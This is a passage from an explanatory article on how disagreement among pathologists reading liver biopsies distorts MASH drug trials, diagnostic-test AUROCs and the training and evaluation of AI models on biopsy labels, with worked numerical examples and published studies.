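Davison and colleagues suggest that the reader may have given higher scores at first because there was pressure to fill the trial, or because every early biopsy was known to come from an untreated patient. Selection would also have raised the first scores, even if the reader was unbiased. Suppose a trial admits patients with a NAS of 4 or more. A patient whose biopsy deserves a 3 is admitted if the pathologist scores it 4, while one whose biopsy deserves a 4 is excluded if the pathologist scores it 3. The enrolled group therefore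 contains more overestimates than underestimates, and its average score falls at the next reading even if no liver has changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes patients on placebo appear to improve.

The choice of baseline reading affected the trial's result. Harrison's slides give the share of patients whose NAS fell by at least two points without their fibrosis worsening. With the second reading as the baseline, as the trial had planned, the share was 29.7% on placebo and 39.5% on the highest dose, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a later analysis that used the original qualifying reading, the shares were 27.7% and 42.6%, a significant difference. The later analysis also counted patients with missing data as failures, so the baseline was not the only change.

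Some caution is warranted because unreliable biopsies are a convenient explanation for a failed trial, and Harrison discloses stock options in Cirius, the company that developed the drug. The disagreement between the readers is real regardless of why it was measured, but it does not show that the drug worked.

### How misreading shrinks a drug's effect

The statistician Amrik Shah works through an invented trial in another slide presentation, *Liver Biopsy Reads*. The trial has 100 patients on a drug and 100 on placebo, all starting at stage F2. Fibrosis truly improves in 30 patients on the drug and 10 on placebo, so the true effect is 20 percentage points. The pathologist recognises 70% of the improved livers and mistakes 20% of the unchanged ones for improved. No error exceeds one stage, so a liver that has worsened is never read as improved.

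| True change | Drug: patients | Drug: read as improved | Placebo: patients | Placebo: read as improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved | 30 | 21 | 10 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 55 | 11 | 60 | 12 |
| Worse | 15 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 32 | 100 | 19 |

The measured effect is 13 points instead of 20. The pathologist made the same kinds of error in both groups, so the effect can shrink this much without any bias against the drug. Misreading hides some real improvements, which are more common on the drug, and adds false ones to both groups. Of the 19 apparent responders on placebo, 12 had not improved.

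A real trial would also require that the patient's MASH had not worsened, which gives the pathologist more scores to misread. Shah assumes this removes another fifth of the responders from each group, leaving 25.6% and 15.2%, a difference of about 10 percentage points.

The smaller effect is harder to detect. Power is the probability that a trial of an effective drug will give a statistically significant result. With 100 patients per group and the usual 5% significance level, power is about 95% for the true rates, 56% for the misread fibrosis rates and 45% once the extra requirement is added. Raising the 56% back to 95% would take about 290 patients per group. But the larger trial would still show an effect of about 13 points, because the added patients' biopsies would be misread at the same rate. A doctor would conclude that nearly eight patients must take the drug for one to benefit, when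 the true number is five, and that difference could matter a good deal for a drug with side effects.

Davison and colleagues simulated the same problem and found that power could drop from above 90% to as low as 40%. At 40% power, six in ten trials of a drug that works would fail. Their simulations covered unreliable entry criteria as well as misread outcomes. If one enrolled patient in five does not have the disease that the drug treats, an effect of 20 points falls to 16 before anyone reads a follow-up biopsy. They estimated that most trials would succeed only if the response rate were about 50% on the drug and 10% on placebo, which they consider unrealistic.

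In EMMINENCE, the drug's apparent effect was smallest on the features the pathologists agreed on least. Dilution would produce this pattern, but so would a drug that had little effect on those features.

### Why other studies report better agreement

The NASH CRN's pathologists reported much better agreement on fibrosis when they introduced their scoring system, with a kappa of 0.84 in *Design and validation of a histological scoring system*. In *Association of Histologic Disease Activity With Progression of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, Kleiner, Brunt and colleagues (2019) give a later kappa of 0.75, which they attribute to the pathology committee's internal quality control, although other papers often attribute it to the 446 patients in the 2019 study.

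A third comparison comes from REGENERATE, a phase 3 trial of obeticholic acid in MASH. In *Utility of pathologist panels for achieving consensus in NASH histologic scoring* (2024), Sanyal, Loomba and colleagues had two panels of three pathologists each read 200 biopsies from 100 of the trial's patients. They calculated the agreement between the panels in two ways. The Shrout–Fleiss method, which they say the NASH CRN used, behaves much like a kappa with quadratic weights. The Cicchetti–Allison method uses linear weights, as Davison and colleagues did.

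| Feature | NASH CRN 2005 (Shrout–Fleiss) | NASH CRN 2019 (Shrout–Fleiss) | REGENERATE panels (Shrout–Fleiss) | REGENERATE panels (linear) | EMMINENCE readers (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Fibrosis | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

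The two REGENERATE columns describe the same readings, so the differences between them show the effect of the formula. Changing it lowers kappa by 0.11 for fibrosis, 0.14 for inflammation and 0.11 for ballooning. If the change would lower the NASH CRN's figures by similar amounts, its pathologists agreed no better than the EMMINENCE readers on inflammation, and slightly worse on ballooning. For fibrosis, the formula would account for about 0.11 of the 0.36 gap between the 2005 figure and EMMINENCE, leaving about 0.25 unexplained.

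Some of it probably comes from case mix. Suppose two pathologists each diagnose MASH correctly in 90% of patients, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of patients, however many of them have MASH. If half the patients have it, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (82 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.64. If nine in ten have it, as might happen in a drug trial, chance agreement rises to 70% and kappa drops to 0.39, although the pathologists are just as accurate.

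The reported kappas for the diagnosis were 0.66 in the NASH CRN's later check and 0.40 in EMMINENCE. The example shows that case mix could cause a difference this large, but does not prove that it did. Three such pathologists would also all agree on 73% of patients, close to the 69% in Harrison's slides. Kleiner and colleagues described a varied group of patients, of whom 24% had no fibrosis, 4% had cirrhosis and 29% had no ballooning. EMMINENCE, by contrast, enrolled only patients whom a pathologist had already judged to have MASH.

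REGENERATE also had a narrow range of patients. Half of those chosen for the panel study were at F3, a third at F2 and the rest at F1. Its panels agreed closely partly because each panel's score already combined three readings. Within the panels, pairs of individual pathologists had kappas of 0.61–0.75 for fibrosis, apparently by the Shrout–Fleiss method. Subtracting 0.11 to adjust for the formula gives roughly 0.50–0.64, not far above the 0.48 in EMMINENCE.

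The effect of training is harder to isolate. Davison and colleagues note that the NASH CRN's pathologists had a consensus training session immediately before the 2005 test of how well their repeat readings agreed, and the group has read biopsies together for years. The REGENERATE pathologists studied a common manual, discussed borderline examples and took proficiency tests. In *Reliability of histologic assessment for NAFLD* (Pai et al., 2022), four liver pathologists had standardised training and several discussions before they scored 40 biopsies covering the full range of disease. The intraclass correlation between them was still only 0.60–0.72, compared with 0.80–0.85 for each pathologist's repeat readings.

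*Effects of interventions on intra- and interobserver agreement* tested a smaller effort with two pathologists and 65 biopsies. The pathologists reviewed example images and used a scoring sheet with written criteria. Davison and colleagues report that agreement did not improve, and that kappa afterwards was 0.56 for fibrosis and 0.18 for ballooning.

A wide range of disease activity among patients does not guarantee good agreement either. *Inter-observer and Intra-observer Agreement in Pathological Evaluation of Non-alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* covered about 100 Iranian patients, spread fairly evenly from low to high NAS. The intraclass correlation between observers was 0.50 for fibrosis and 0.01 for ballooning.

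The formula therefore explains about a third of the gap in fibrosis agreement between EMMINENCE and the 2005 study. Case mix and training account for the rest, in unknown proportions. To separate their effects, the NASH CRN's pathologists would have to read the EMMINENCE slides. Until they do, a developer who claims that a model "matches expert agreement" can use either 0.48 or 0.84 as the benchmark.

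### Slips and lasting differences over ballooning

A pathologist may miss a ballooned cell through inattention, or may see it and not consider it ballooned. Unlike a grade from 0 to 2, marks on individual cells can distinguish these errors. In *Complexity of ballooned hepatocyte feature recognition* (Brunt, Clouston and colleagues, 2022), nine internationally known liver pathologists circled every cell they considered ballooned in ten biopsy images, each with about 8,150 liver cells. Three months later, without being told, they received the same images again, some rotated or mirrored. They circled ballooned cells again in three of the images and decided for each of the ten whether the patient had MASH.

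Between them, the nine pathologists circled 1,188 cells, but 707 of these were circled by only one pathologist. A majority agreed on 133 cells, and all nine agreed on one cell.

On average, pathologists circled only 55% of the cells that they had marked three months earlier. Averaged over all pairs of different pathologists, one circled about 37% of the cells that the other had circled. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the repeat test used only three of the images. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement about individual cells comes from individual pathologists being inconsistent, and that differences between pathologists add to it.

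Some of those differences were lasting. Pathologist F circled 596 cells and Pathologist G only 119. F also marked two-thirds of the cells G circled, so G seems mostly to have applied a stricter version of F's standard. Pathologist H circled 122 cells, about as many as G, but F marked only 39% of them, so F and H apparently had different ideas of what a ballooned cell looks like. The typical cell H circled was about twice as wide as F's, but restricting the comparison to large cells hardly improved agreement among the nine pathologists.

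These differences carried over into the diagnosis. Pathologist I diagnosed MASH in all ten images and Pathologist H in only one. Kappa for the nine pathologists was 0.13 and rose only to 0.20 without H. In six instances, a pathologist diagnosed MASH in an image where they had earlier found no ballooned cells, although pathologists generally consider ballooning essential to the diagnosis.

Ten images are too few for a precise kappa, and Brunt and colleagues gave no guidance on what to count because they wanted to see how each expert worked independently. But four of the nine experts belonged to the NASH CRN's pathology group, and they agreed no better than the others, so years of reading together had not produced a shared definition of which cells to count.

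Consistent differences also appear outside expert groups. In the Japanese study *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease*, local pathologists diagnosed steatohepatitis in 54% of 150 patients and the two central experts in 34%. The central experts also gave lower scores for fibrosis and for every component of the NAS. Random errors would have gone in both directions. A model trained on the local labels would also tend to give higher scores than the central experts.

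Disagreement over ballooning matters especially in drug trials because regulators define resolution of MASH as a ballooning score of 0 with little or no inflammation. One doubtful cell can therefore decide whether a patient meets the definition. Harrison's slides show the effect of this requirement in REGENERATE. Under the full definition, MASH resolved without worse fibrosis in 8.0% of patients on placebo and 11.7% on the higher dose of obeticholic acid, a difference that was not significant. When the trial's researchers instead used the pathologist's overall diagnosis, without separate requirements for ballooning and inflammation, the figures were 12.2% and 23.1%, a highly significant difference. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weak evidence for the drug, but it shows how much the result depended on the definition.

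### What a consensus panel can repair

The usual remedy is to have several pathologists read each biopsy. Sanyal and colleagues report that in the phase 2 trial of semaglutide for MASH, two pathologists read every slide and agreed on all the features in only 24% of assessments, so most biopsies needed a discussion. *Semaglutide 2.4 mg in Participants With Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis* describes how the later phase 3 trial, ESSENCE, uses six pathologists in three pairs. A computer or coordinator assigns each patient's slides to a pair at random, and a third pathologist decides if the two still disagree after a call. Random assignment keeps differences in strictness between pairs from favouring the drug or the placebo, but the pairs may still apply different thresholds, so anyone who uses the labels to train a model should know which pair supplied each one.

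The REGENERATE panels used three readers from the start. Each pathologist scored the slides alone, and any score that at least two of them gave became the panel's score. This settled 97–99% of the slides for steatosis, 91–93% for fibrosis, 88–92% for ballooning and 84–91% for inflammation. The three discussed only the remaining slides, without seeing their earlier scores.

These percentages overstate how well the readers agreed. Ballooning has only three grades, so three readers fail to produce a majority only when each picks a different one. Readers who chose grades at random would produce a majority 78% of the time. The kappa of 0.51 between the two panels is a better guide to how reliable the ballooning scores were. The method looks more useful for fibrosis, where the panels reached a kappa of 0.71.

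A panel of three can correct slips, because two colleagues can outvote a pathologist who overlooks something, but it works less well when pathologists have lasting differences. The result then depends on who sits on the panel, and the verdict alone may not reveal the disagreement. In the study by Brunt and colleagues, five of the nine experts diagnosed MASH in the sixth image and four did not. A panel of Pathologists A, B and F would have diagnosed MASH unanimously, and a panel of C, D and G would have unanimously ruled it out. Of the 84 possible panels of three, 50 would have diagnosed it and 34 would not.

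Shared training can reduce this problem, but it also makes agreement harder to interpret. All six REGENERATE pathologists learned from the same manual, and one senior pathologist led their sessions. Shah points out that kappa also rises when readers agree on a wrong answer. If the manual set the threshold for ballooning too low, both panels would score it too high and still agree with each other. Intercept, which makes obeticholic acid, sponsored the panel study, and one of the study's stated aims was to support the trial's original results. Sanyal and colleagues warn that agreement may be lower in a full phase 3 trial, where more pathologists read biopsies over a longer period.

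Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant member can sway the joint discussions. In REGENERATE this could affect only the few slides without a majority, up to about 16% for inflammation. In a two-reader trial like the phase 2 semaglutide study, it could affect most biopsies. Comparing the pathologists' initial scores with the final ones can reveal this influence. If the final score matches the same pathologist's first reading nearly every time the two disagree, that pathologist is in effect the only reader for the difficult slides. That person may be the better pathologist, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone.

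Under the REGENERATE rules, a slide was "not evaluable" for any feature still in dispute after discussion. This is reasonable in a trial, but if a developer drops such slides from a test set, the model is tested only on the easier cases and its measured accuracy rises. Majority labels also hide disagreement. By Harrison's figures, more than half of the EMMINENCE ballooning grades would have come from a divided panel.

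Brunt and colleagues then trained software on the cells that their experts had circled. When trained on the 133 cells that a majority had circled, the software marked 88 cells in the same ten images, and only 22 of them were among the 133. Its sensitivity was 17%, while the individual pathologists ranged from 44% to 94%. This was a poor result, especially because the software had been trained on those images. But the comparison also favoured the pathologists, because each one's marks had helped to decide which cells had a majority. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to score each pathologist against the other eight, and the software against the same eight.

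## What a perfect test would score against an imperfect biopsy

A test that always gave the true stage of fibrosis would still disagree with some biopsies, because some biopsies are wrong. In *Exceeding the limits of liver histology markers* (2009), Mehta, Lau and colleagues calculated how much this would lower the test's score. At the time, blood tests for hepatitis C had AUROCs of up to 0.88 for significant fibrosis (F2 or higher), which many doctors thought too low to replace biopsy. Mehta and colleagues suspected that these scores were partly due to errors in the biopsies.

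### The calculation

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have significant fibrosis, and the biopsy is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The perfect test classifies every patient correctly.

| | Biopsy positive | Biopsy negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant fibrosis (test positive) | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| No significant fibrosis (test negative) | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

A researcher who treats the biopsy as the truth reads this table by column and counts the biopsy's 100 errors as errors by the test. The perfect test is positive in 360 of the 420 biopsy-positive patients, so its sensitivity appears to be 86%. It is negative in 540 of the 580 biopsy-negative patients, so its specificity appears to be 93%. The AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, because tied pairs count as half, so it appears to be 0.89.

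The same count works for an imperfect test. Let *p* be the prevalence of disease, *Se* and *Sp* the test's true sensitivity and specificity, and *b* and *c* the biopsy's sensitivity and specificity. Then

observed sensitivity = [*Se* × *b* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)] ÷ [*b* × *p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

observed specificity = [*Sp* × *c* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *Se*)(1 − *b*) × *p*] ÷ [*c* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*) × *p*].

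A test's apparent sensitivity is the number of patients who are positive on both the test and the biopsy, rightly or wrongly, divided by the number with a positive biopsy. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a blood test with a true sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 70%, in a population where 30% have the disease. Against a biopsy that is 85% sensitive and 90% specific, the blood test would appear to have a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 66%.

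Both formulas assume that the errors are independent. Among patients with the same true state, those with a wrong biopsy must be no more likely than the others to have a wrong test result. Under that assumption, the formulas reduce to a straight line for the AUROC:

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

where PPV and NPV are the biopsy's own predictive values, here 360/420 and 540/580. The same relationship appears in a paper on document search, *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019), so it is not peculiar to livers. It gives the following limits for a perfect test:

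| Prevalence of significant fibrosis | Biopsy 90% sensitive and specific | Biopsy 80% sensitive and specific |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The limit is lowest where disease is rare, because false positives make up a larger share of the positive biopsies. At 10% prevalence, even the better biopsy produces as many false positives as true positives.

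One figure in the original paper does not match this table. For the 80% biopsy, Mehta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.76 at 40% prevalence, but their own formula gives that value at 30%. They define a "perfect" test as one with a true AUROC of 0.99, which explains almost none of the gap, because the formula then gives 0.79 at 40% prevalence and 0.76 at 30%. Elsewhere, they work backwards from an observed AUROC of 0.76 and find a true AUROC of 0.93–0.99 for prevalences of 30–50%. That agrees with the formula, so the printed 40% is probably a slip.

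The assumed accuracy of 80–90% is an estimate. Mehta and colleagues note that biopsies from the two lobes gave different results for significant fibrosis in 10% of the patients Regev and colleagues studied, and that two pathologists agree about it on roughly 85% of slides. These disagreement rates overstate the error of a single biopsy, since usually only one of the two results is wrong. If the errors are independent, these figures imply that about 5% of cores and 8% of readings are wrong, or about 13% of biopsies overall. The resulting accuracy of about 87% is within the assumed range, but it leaves out any error that both lobes or both pathologists share.

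Published AUROCs for blood tests were 0.76 to 0.88, about the same range that Mehta and colleagues calculated for a perfect test. They concluded that a perfect test might already exist unrecognised, and that researchers should judge tests by what later happens to patients.

They also wrote that biopsy error makes it impossible to tell a perfect test from an inadequate one, which goes too far. A test's measured score rises linearly with its true score, so the better test still scores higher when both are compared with the same biopsies, but the gap shrinks. With a biopsy that is 80% accurate and a prevalence of 40%, a true difference of 0.10 appears as 0.06, so the comparison needs more patients. *Comparison of accuracy of fibrosis degree classifications*, a study of blood tests and elastography in hepatitis C, relies on the argument that biopsy error lowers every test's measured accuracy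 but leaves the comparison between them sound, provided that the error affects all the tests alike.

### When a test repeats the biopsy's mistakes

That condition can fail. In *Liver biopsy*, an editorial in the same issue, Bedossa and Carrat (2009) pointed out that elastography and blood tests relate to biopsy differently. Elastography measures a physical property of the liver, and researchers use biopsies only to choose the cut-offs. A blood test such as FibroTest is a formula that its developers have adjusted to reproduce biopsy stages as closely as possible, including any wrong ones. If its errors coincide with the biopsy's, its AUROC could in theory reach 1.0, and any shortfall would come from the blood test rather than the biopsy.

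This could happen with the 1,000 patients above. The biopsy was wrong about 100 of them, with 60 false positives and 40 false negatives. Suppose a test repeats half of those mistakes, 30 false positives and 20 false negatives, and is right about everyone else.

| Test | Patients it gets wrong | True sensitivity and specificity | Sensitivity against biopsy | Specificity against biopsy | AUROC against biopsy |
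|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 100% | 86% | 93% | 0.89 |
| Errors independent of the biopsy's | 50 | 95% | 82% | 89% | 0.85 |
| Repeats half of the biopsy's errors | 50 | 95% | 93% | 97% | 0.95 |
| Repeats all of the biopsy's errors | 100 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The least accurate test gets the highest score, and the perfect test comes third. The scores of the two tests that are each wrong about 50 patients differ by nearly 0.1. Mehta and colleagues conceded that correlated errors could be mistaken for an improvement in a test, and that this "probably already occurs".

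A blood test can reproduce some biopsy errors but not others. Whether the needle hits or misses a scarred patch does not affect the blood, so a blood test cannot repeat this sampling error in new patients. It could do so only in the patients used to develop it, if its formula was flexible enough to memorise their results. But if the pathologist tends to assign too high a stage when the liver is inflamed, a blood test that includes markers of inflammation can reproduce this bias. Elastography can too, because inflammation also stiffens the liver. A model that reads the biopsy slides is subject to the sampling error in every patient, including new ones.

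### Mistakes close to the cut-off

Correlation can also arise without any copying. The calculation treats every patient with significant fibrosis as equally easy to miss, but a biopsy is much more likely to go wrong near the cut-off. Suppose that the same 1,000 patients fall into four groups:

| True extent of scarring | Patients | Biopsy positive |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the cut-off | 200 | 200 |
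| Just above | 200 | 160 |
| Just below | 300 | 60 |
| Little or none | 300 | 0 |

The biopsy is still 90% sensitive and 90% specific overall. A test that ranked these four groups in the right order would now have an AUROC of 0.95 instead of 0.89, because each mislabeled patient ranks close to the patients who were correctly given the same label. If the test gave only a yes-or-no answer, its AUROC would still be 0.89.

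This pattern is more realistic than evenly spread errors, because when the two lobes differed in the study by Regev and colleagues, they nearly always differed by one stage. The limits in the earlier table are therefore firmer for sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off than for the AUROC of a continuous score.

### Why a low score may still mean a poor test

Developers who are tempted to blame the biopsy for a disappointing result would need to know how accurate the biopsies in that study were, and this is usually unknown. At 50% prevalence, an observed AUROC of 0.76 implies a true AUROC of 0.93 if the biopsy is 80% accurate but only 0.83 if it is 90% accurate, even when the errors are independent.

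*Three Neglected STARD Criteria Reduce the Uncertainty of the Liver Fibrosis Biomarker* (2025), whose authors include employees of FibroTest's maker, BioPredictive, makes the strongest version of this argument. It states that biopsies with a median length of 17 mm misclassify 30% of patients, which would limit even a perfect test to an AUROC of 0.70. Yet in the same paper, a newer version of FibroTest had an AUROC of 0.77 for early fibrosis in 402 patients with type 2 diabetes. The two figures come from different samples and use different definitions, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but 0.70 is clearly not a general limit.

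The same paper also split the biopsies by length. If short cores were lowering the score, the test should have agreed better with the long ones. The abstract reports a version of the AUROC that averages over pairs of stages as 0.90 for long biopsies and 0.88 for short ones, but the results section gives 0.85 for long and 0.86 for short. Length made little difference in either set of figures.

A better check is to see how another test scores against the same biopsies. Fernandes, Perazzo and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Class Analysis of Noninvasive Methods and Liver Biopsy*, used three tests in 117 patients with hepatitis C in Rio de Janeiro. For significant fibrosis, elastography had an AUROC of 0.87, and two blood tests, APRI and ELF, each had 0.81. All three were scored against the same biopsy labels, so label errors that still allowed an AUROC of 0.87 cannot by themselves explain the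 blood tests' 0.81. The sample is small enough for chance to explain the gap, and elastography may share more of the biopsy's errors. Still, a developer who blames the biopsy for a low score should have to explain why a competing test scored higher against the same biopsies.

Bedossa and Carrat describe how elastography's AUROC is about 0.90 for cirrhosis but falls as researchers widen the definition of disease to include F3 and then F2. The labels may be getting worse, because biopsies identify the middle stages less reliably than cirrhosis. Stiffness may also be a poor guide to early scarring, and the AUROC alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

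### What a model learns from wrong labels

An AI model fitted to biopsies resembles the blood tests that Bedossa and Carrat criticised, but is far more flexible. The effect of wrong labels on what it learns depends on whether most similar patients are labelled correctly.

Suppose 50 patients have F3 fibrosis and nearly identical scans, but the biopsy missed the bridging fibrosis in 10 of them, so they were labelled F2. A model that makes the same prediction for similar patients fits these labels best by predicting F3. That is correct for all 50 patients, even though a fifth of the training labels were wrong. On new patients with equally unreliable labels, the model would appear only 80% accurate.

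If 50 patients have F2 fibrosis and inflamed livers, and the pathologist wrongly stages 35 of them as F3, a model fits those labels best by answering F3 for all 50. The model is then wrong about every patient, including the 15 the pathologist staged correctly. Training it on more patients labeled by the same pathologist would only reinforce the error.

Mathematical work on noisy labels makes much the same distinction. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that if labels flip at random, at one rate for positives and another for negatives, the model with the highest expected AUROC on the noisy labels also has the highest on the true ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends this to labels that are wrong mostly near the boundary between the classes, which is roughly the pattern of biopsy errors. But *Noise tolerance of learning to rank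 under class-conditional label noise* (2022), which deals with search results, offers no guarantee when the error rate can vary arbitrarily from one query to another. Errors from a pathologist who overstages inflamed livers, or from a hospital with short cores, are closer to that case. The favourable results also depend on having plenty of data, and liver studies often have only a few hundred biopsies.

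An intensive care experiment suggests that models can strongly reflect the habits of the clinicians who label their training data. For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, researchers trained a separate model on the labels of each of 11 clinicians, then ran all the models on patients from elsewhere. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.26. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between models, but the researchers thought it was too great for the clinicians to be interchangeable. They suggest checking how well a model can learn each clinician's labels before combining them. That would help to exclude erratic labellers, but it wouldn't catch a pathologist who is consistently wrong.

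Wrong test labels can also hide the difference between a good model and a bad one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that if experts side with the majority on 60% of difficult cases, another expert should score about 60% against the majority label, while someone guessing between two answers would score 50%. On cases where 90% of experts agree, the expert scores 90% and the guesser still scores 50%.

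Elangovan and colleagues had three radiologists and four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1, read 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. They scored the readings by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. For spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists scored 0.98 when the five labellers had been unanimous, and GPT-5.1 scored more than 0.22 lower. When the labellers had split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. A single average over all the images would have hidden the models' weakness on the clear cases.

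The pathologists in EMMINENCE gave the same ballooning grade to fewer than half of the slides, so a claim that a model "performs like a pathologist" on such slides may mean very little. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement. That is better than discarding the slides on which pathologists disagree, since those are where a doctor might most want help.

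### Estimating accuracy without a correct answer

A latent class model is meant to estimate test accuracy without a reference standard. It treats the patient's true state as unknown and is fitted by finding the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how often each combination of test results occurs. Four yes-or-no tests have 16 possible combinations of results, whose frequencies provide 15 independent pieces of information. The model has nine unknowns, which are the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Two tests would provide only three pieces of information for five unknowns, so there would be no unique answer.

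Fernandes and colleagues fitted such a model to elastography, APRI, ELF and biopsy. For significant fibrosis, they estimated that biopsy was 86% sensitive and 91% specific, close to what Mehta and colleagues had assumed. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 68–100% and 79–100%.

For cirrhosis, the model estimated the biopsy's sensitivity at 30%. The pathologist had found cirrhosis in 8 of the 117 patients, so the model implies that about 27 had it. That is hard to believe, because in the virtual biopsies described earlier, a pathologist recognised cirrhosis in 59% of samples from even the mildest cirrhotic livers, and the cores in Fernandes and colleagues' study had a respectable median length of 20 mm.

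The problem probably comes from assuming that the tests' errors are independent. Inflammation raises both liver stiffness and the enzyme level in APRI's formula, so these tests can be wrong together. The model can't distinguish this shared error from correct agreement, so it counts the biopsy as having missed the disease. Fernandes and colleagues report similar results when they allowed the non-invasive tests to depend on each other, but with only eight positive biopsies, that check could not have settled much.

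Another option is a composite reference standard, which combines several methods by a fixed rule. The choice of rule affects how well a perfect test can score. Suppose two methods are each 90% sensitive and 90% specific, with independent errors. Calling a patient diseased if either is positive gives 99% sensitivity but only 81% specificity. At 40% prevalence, a perfect yes-or-no test would score 0.88 against this composite, slightly lower than against one method alone. Requiring both to be positive raises the score to 0.93, and taking the majority of three such methods raises it to 0.97. The gain is smaller if the methods share errors.

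The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that researchers should construct a composite reference standard independently of the new test's results, ideally before they collect any samples. A composite that includes elastography would make any new test that also uses liver stiffness look more accurate than it is. It might also change what counts as disease, because a stiff, inflamed liver with little scarring could qualify.

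### Why rechecking only the disagreements is biased

In discrepant resolution, evaluators accept the biopsy result where it agrees with the new test and recheck only the patients on whom the two differ. This saves work, but it can raise the new test's score even if the recheck is uninformative.

A new test that is truly 80% sensitive and 80% specific would disagree with the 90% accurate biopsy on 260 of the same 1,000 patients, if the two methods' errors were independent.

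| How the 260 disagreements are settled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy assumed right | 71% | 76% |
| Perfect recheck | 82% | 82% |
| Coin toss | 86% | 88% |
| The test's true accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Every disagreement with the biopsy is initially counted as an error by the new test, so rechecking the disagreements can only reduce the test's error count. Even deciding each one by coin toss would remove half of these errors on average. A perfect recheck gives a much more accurate estimate but still overestimates the test's accuracy, because the test and the biopsy are both wrong about 20 patients, who are not rechecked because the two results agree.

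Correlated errors make this far worse. The earlier test that repeated half of the biopsy's mistakes disagreed with the biopsy on only 50 patients, and it was right about all of them. A perfect recheck of those 50 would make the test appear 100% sensitive and specific, even though it is wrong about 50 other patients.

As an alternative, the FDA guidance suggests also rechecking a random sample of the patients on whom the methods agree, and adjusting the estimates for the fraction sampled. Rechecking one in ten of the 740 agreements above would find about two of the 20 shared errors, and each would count as ten. The sample has to be large for the estimate to be stable. The recheck also has to be more accurate than the biopsy, and the difficulty of finding a more accurate test is the original problem.

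Under the guidance, researchers should report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity when no acceptable reference standard exists. These are calculated the same way, but the names don't imply that the comparison method is correct.

### Scoring against a spread of opinions

When several pathologists have read each slide, researchers can keep every reading instead of reducing them to one label. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, define a "soft" AUROC that accounts for the disagreement between readings. In the following invented example, three pathologists each read the same four slides, and two models ranked the slides from most to least likely to show advanced fibrosis.

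| Slide | Pathologists who see advanced fibrosis | Majority label | Model 1's ranking | Model 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3 of 3 | Advanced | 1st | 2nd |
| X | 2 of 3 | Advanced | 3rd | 1st |
| Y | 1 of 3 | Not advanced | 2nd | 4th |
| Z | 0 of 3 | Not advanced | 4th | 3rd |

Against the majority labels, Model 2 has an AUROC of 1.00 because it ranks W and X above Y and Z. Model 1 ranks Y above X and scores 0.75. The soft version multiplies, for each pair of slides, the share of pathologists who called the higher-ranked slide advanced by the share who called the lower-ranked slide not advanced. It adds up these products and divides by the sum of all slides' "advanced" shares times the sum of their "not advanced" shares, here 2 × 2. On the soft version, Model 1 scores 0.78 and Model 2 scores 0.69.

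The order reverses because Model 1 swapped only the two slides on which the pathologists disagreed, while Model 2 twice misordered a disputed slide and a unanimous one, putting X above W and Z above Y. Neither error showed up under the majority labels. Even a model that ranked all four slides perfectly would score only 0.86, so a soft AUROC means little unless its maximum is reported beside it.

Lionetti and colleagues compared the ordinary and soft scores of four image models on skin photographs and chest X-rays. For scarring of the lungs, the two kinds of AUROC were almost perfectly correlated across the models (R² of 0.98). For collapsed lungs, R² was only 0.47, and the two scores ranked different models first. An R² from four models is imprecise, but using soft scores also changed the rankings in additional experiments with fully trained models and with entries from a public leaderboard.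 When the researchers resampled the annotations, the soft scores gave more stable rankings than the ordinary ones.

A share of two out of three is uncertain, since another three pathologists might have split differently. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) account for this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They used photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each ranked the likely diagnoses out of 419 possibilities. They generated 1,000 plausible sets of correct answers from those rankings with a statistical model, scored each classifier against every set and averaged the results.

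A simplified version for the liver would start with no preference between "advanced" and "not advanced" and treat each pathologist's reading as independent evidence. The probability that most pathologists would see advanced fibrosis is then 69% if two of three see it and 94% if all three do. A model that answers "advanced" would score 0.69 points on the divided slide and 0.94 on the unanimous one, instead of a full point on each.

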